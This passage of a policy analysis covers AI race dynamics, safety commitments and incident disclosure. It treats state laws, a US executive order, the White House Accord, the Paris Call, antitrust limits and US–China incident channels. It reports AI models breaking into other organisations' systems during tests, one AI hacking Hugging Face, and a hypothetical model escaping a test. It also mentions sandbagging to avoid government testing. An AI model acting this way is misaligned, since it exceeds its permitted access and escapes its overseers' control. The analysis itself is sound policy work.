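Bitter rivals, with an enmity (*e*) of 1, need at least a 50% chance of catching a cheat, while rivals with an enmity of 0.2 need only 10%.

False alarms make this harder. If honest conduct has a 20% chance of looking like cheating and ending the arrangement, keeping the promise is worth 0.4 to a bitter rival instead of 0.5. The chance of catching a cheat must then be at least 60% to deter cheating. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, participants tended to play unsafe after seeing their rival do so, and a mistaken report could prompt the same response.

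A careless company can claim to be careful, so a rival should believe the claim only if lying would be expensive. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation of its new AI safety law. Anthropic was spending that much on computing about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Lawsuits and lost customers could cost far more, but only if someone discovers the lie.

Even an honest claim about safety can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose that, in the 2013 model, the leader is ahead by 0.2 in capability and enmity is 0.5. The leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4 without being overtaken. Now suppose it publicly commits to 0.5. The runner-up's expected payoff is 0.25 if it lets the leader win, but almost 0.3 if it overtakes with a safety level just under 0.3. It therefore overtakes, and the risk of disaster rises from 60% to just over 70%. If full precautions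 take six months, the increase from 0.4 to 0.5 that prompted this amounts to about 18 days of extra testing.

In general, if the leader's safety level is *s* and the gap is Δ, the runner-up's gain from overtaking is about

(*s* − Δ) − (1 − *e*)*s* = *es* − Δ.

A rival has less to fear from losing to a more careful leader, and the term (1 − *e*)*s* represents this reassurance. But a more careful leader is also slower, and unless enmity is zero, this second effect is larger. This applies only to precautions that take time. If a company discloses that it has hired more security staff or monitors its AI agents, a rival learns that the company is careful without learning when its development will be paused.

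Companies have made their own safety rules depend on what their rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which covers how it handles dangerous capabilities, so that it could relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and not to increase the overall risk of severe harm by much. Under such a rule, news that one company has been careless can lead another to lower its standards. The public announcement would warn governments, but it could also give a third company an excuse to relax its own safeguards.

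According to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Amodei said that democracies should slow down only as far as they could without losing American companies' lead over China. The length of such a pause depends on how large people think the lead is. Judging by how far Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged behind American models when it appeared, the pause would be about two months. The condition also gives Beijing little reason to slow down in return, since faster Chinese progress would shorten the American pause and slower progress would only preserve the American lead. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry replied by condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

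### Incident reports

An incident report can help other developers avoid the same failure, but it may also reveal what a model can do. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The disclosure could prompt another laboratory to check whether its own tests were connected to the internet. The laboratory could also learn that Claude could break into real systems without anyone intending it to. A report with technical details might show a criminal where the weaknesses were.

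Foreign governments and their newspapers read these disclosures. In his or her article, Chen cited the four break-ins, Anthropic's report on misuse of Claude and OpenAI's announcement about Astra's hacking abilities to argue that nobody could win a race and escape the risks, so the United States should cooperate. The argument suited Beijing, but it was still a call for less competition. The article doesn't show what Chinese officials concluded privately, or whether Chinese developers changed their plans.

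Counting published incidents is a poor way to judge which companies are careful. Suppose one company has 20 incidents and detects half, while another has 40 and detects a tenth. If both publish everything they find, the careful company reports 10 and the careless one reports 4. A company that expects the public or its rivals to misread these numbers has a reason to look less hard for incidents.

Legal liability encourages companies to prevent incidents, but it also adds to their reasons for keeping quiet about those nobody else has noticed. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit because its AI hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" from its AI's actions.

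An incident report may also leave out why the incident happened. According to Duball, the New York Times found that OpenAI had ignored security concerns its staff raised months before the Hugging Face hack. Emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. Those emails are more useful than a description of the hack for judging whether competition is eroding safety, but the public learned of them from journalists.

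Incident disclosures can prompt a shared response. According to Duball, concern grew before a White House meeting in September 2026 partly because of the series of cybersecurity incidents and partly because developers themselves had called for a slowdown. Six companies signed new safety commitments at the meeting. The commitments were weak, but the companies might not have signed them if each had known only about its own failures.

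### What the state laws send to whom

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires different disclosures to the public and to the state. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, large developers must publish a framework that states which capabilities they consider catastrophic risks, how they reduce those risks and who is responsible. They must review it every year and publish any change within 30 days. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model, including any role outside evaluators played. The law forbids false statements about catastrophic risks or compliance with the framework, which makes developers' claims to be careful somewhat more believable.

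The 30-day limit may be too long to reassure a rival. A company that loosened its framework and announced the change a month later could gain as much time as separated GPT-6 Astra from Claude Fable 5.1 in September. Requiring notice before any loosening takes effect would remove that advantage.

Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. FPF's *California's SB 53* explains that developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or injury. Critical incidents include catastrophes, losses of control that cause injury or major property damage, and models deliberately evading their developers' safeguards. Break-ins like the four that Anthropic disclosed might not qualify unless they caused serious damage. Much of what the public knows about AI incidents may therefore still depend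 on companies volunteering it.

DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the reports are exempt from the state's public records act, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies.

Developers also send the office assessments of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. They can submit these confidentially, according to the law firm Sidley's copy of the bill. These assessments are probably the most sensitive disclosure the law requires, because a risk assessment of an unreleased model would show a rival how far ahead the developer was.

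New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

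The table compares these laws with three voluntary arrangements. Rivals can see whatever the public can.

| | What the public sees | What governments receive | Outside checks | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frameworks, model reports | Incident reports, assessments of internal use | None required | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frameworks | Incident reports within 72 hours | None required | From 2027 |
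| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to California | Similar to California | Yearly audit from 2028 | From 2027 |
| US order, June 2026 | Little, since the framework is secret | Models before release | Government tests | No |
| White House Accord | Plan for safety controls | No fixed reports | Auditor that the company hires | No |
| Paris Call | No fixed reports | Alerts about serious incidents | Testing "where appropriate" | No |

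Confidential reporting stops a rival from seeing when a careful company is not advancing. But it also stops the rival from learning that the company is careful, so it can't support a promise to be safe as long as the other company is. A regulator could help by publishing only whether each company had kept to its framework. It would need to examine the companies closely enough to make those findings reliable, and one state's emergency office may not have the staff.

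### A test that few people can see

An executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up early government access to powerful models. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, three agencies had 60 days to create classified tests of models' hacking abilities. They would also decide how capable a model must be to be covered, and design a voluntary framework for developers. Alston Privacy's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* reports that the order disclaims any power to require licences or approval before release.

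The government can have a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May had allowed 90 days, while some industry officials had wanted 14. A 30-day wait could erase a one-month lead over another American company that didn't have to wait. It would use up about half of the 64-day lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a 90-day wait would have been longer than that lead.

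The government met its deadline of 1 August but didn't publish the framework. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. In September a coalition asked the president to release it (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy obtained 132 pages of records that month through a lawsuit. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who published some of them, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly". By November the administration had refused to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

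There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train a model to do badly and avoid being covered, and a foreign government could learn which kinds of attack worried American officials. But these risks don't justify hiding which models the framework covers, how long reviews take or what happens after an alarming result. If companies can't tell whether their competitors have to wait, each may suspect that it will lose its lead by being cautious. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) argues that the secrecy favours companies that are already ahead, because the largest companies have apparently read the rules, while open-source developers mostly haven't.

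### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give safety staff enough authority, hire outside auditors and have independent board committees review progress. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but nobody could enforce them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

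The companies agreed that by the end of December each would form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, they should have minimum standards for those controls in place and will aim to hold a board review. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

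An auditor could tell rivals that a company was careful without revealing its schedule. Rivals should believe this less if the auditor often passes careless companies. Suppose half of all companies are careful and the auditor passes 95% of those. If it also passes 50% of careless companies, a company that passes has a 66% chance of being careful. If it passes only 10% of careless companies, the chance is 90%. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer a lenient one, so rivals would need to know how the auditor tested the company.

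Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, signed the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. Its text, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories promised mechanisms for shutting models down, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the agreement was too weak.

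In October, President Macron had reported support for public, independent assessments, faster alerts and more accountability for developers (Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*). The signed text set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, so the alerts may not reach the governments and companies most likely to misread an incident.

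### What companies may tell each other

Competing companies can't simply agree to slow down and check on each other. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and good intentions are not always a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings.

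AI companies already face this risk. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies in September, alleging that their leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

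Antitrust law restricts the sharing of some kinds of information less than others. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and contrasted such technical information with prices, output and business plans. By the same reasoning, AI companies can probably warn each other about a new way to bypass safeguards, or a test that gave a model internet access. Planned release dates and training schedules are much riskier to share, although rivals would need something like them to check that everyone was slowing down, as Fudenberg and Koh's model requires.

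Companies could send their schedules to a government agency or an independent auditor, which would report only whether each company had stayed within a limit. Companies would then exchange less sensitive information about their plans, but a private agreement on the limit could still be illegal. A law that set the limit would avoid this problem because the companies would not have to agree on one themselves.

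### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington in September 2026. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House also announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's statements, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In China's more general account of the talks, Xi said that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’*.

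These arrangements don't include inspections or limits on development, but a channel for reporting incidents could still prevent one dangerous mistake. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. A message explaining the accident would do little to convince Beijing once it had discovered the intrusion, because a real attacker would send the same message.

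An early warning is easier to believe. Suppose Beijing would otherwise think an attack and an accident equally likely. If Washington would warn Beijing before it discovered the incident in 80% of accidents but only 5% of attacks, a warning should lower Beijing's estimate of the probability of an attack from 50% to about 6%. But Washington would first have to learn of the accident, which depends on how quickly the developer notices and reports it. California's normal 15-day reporting deadline would often be too late. Washington might also stay silent and hope that nobody noticed, because a warning would mean admitting that an American company had lost control of a model that could break into a power company.
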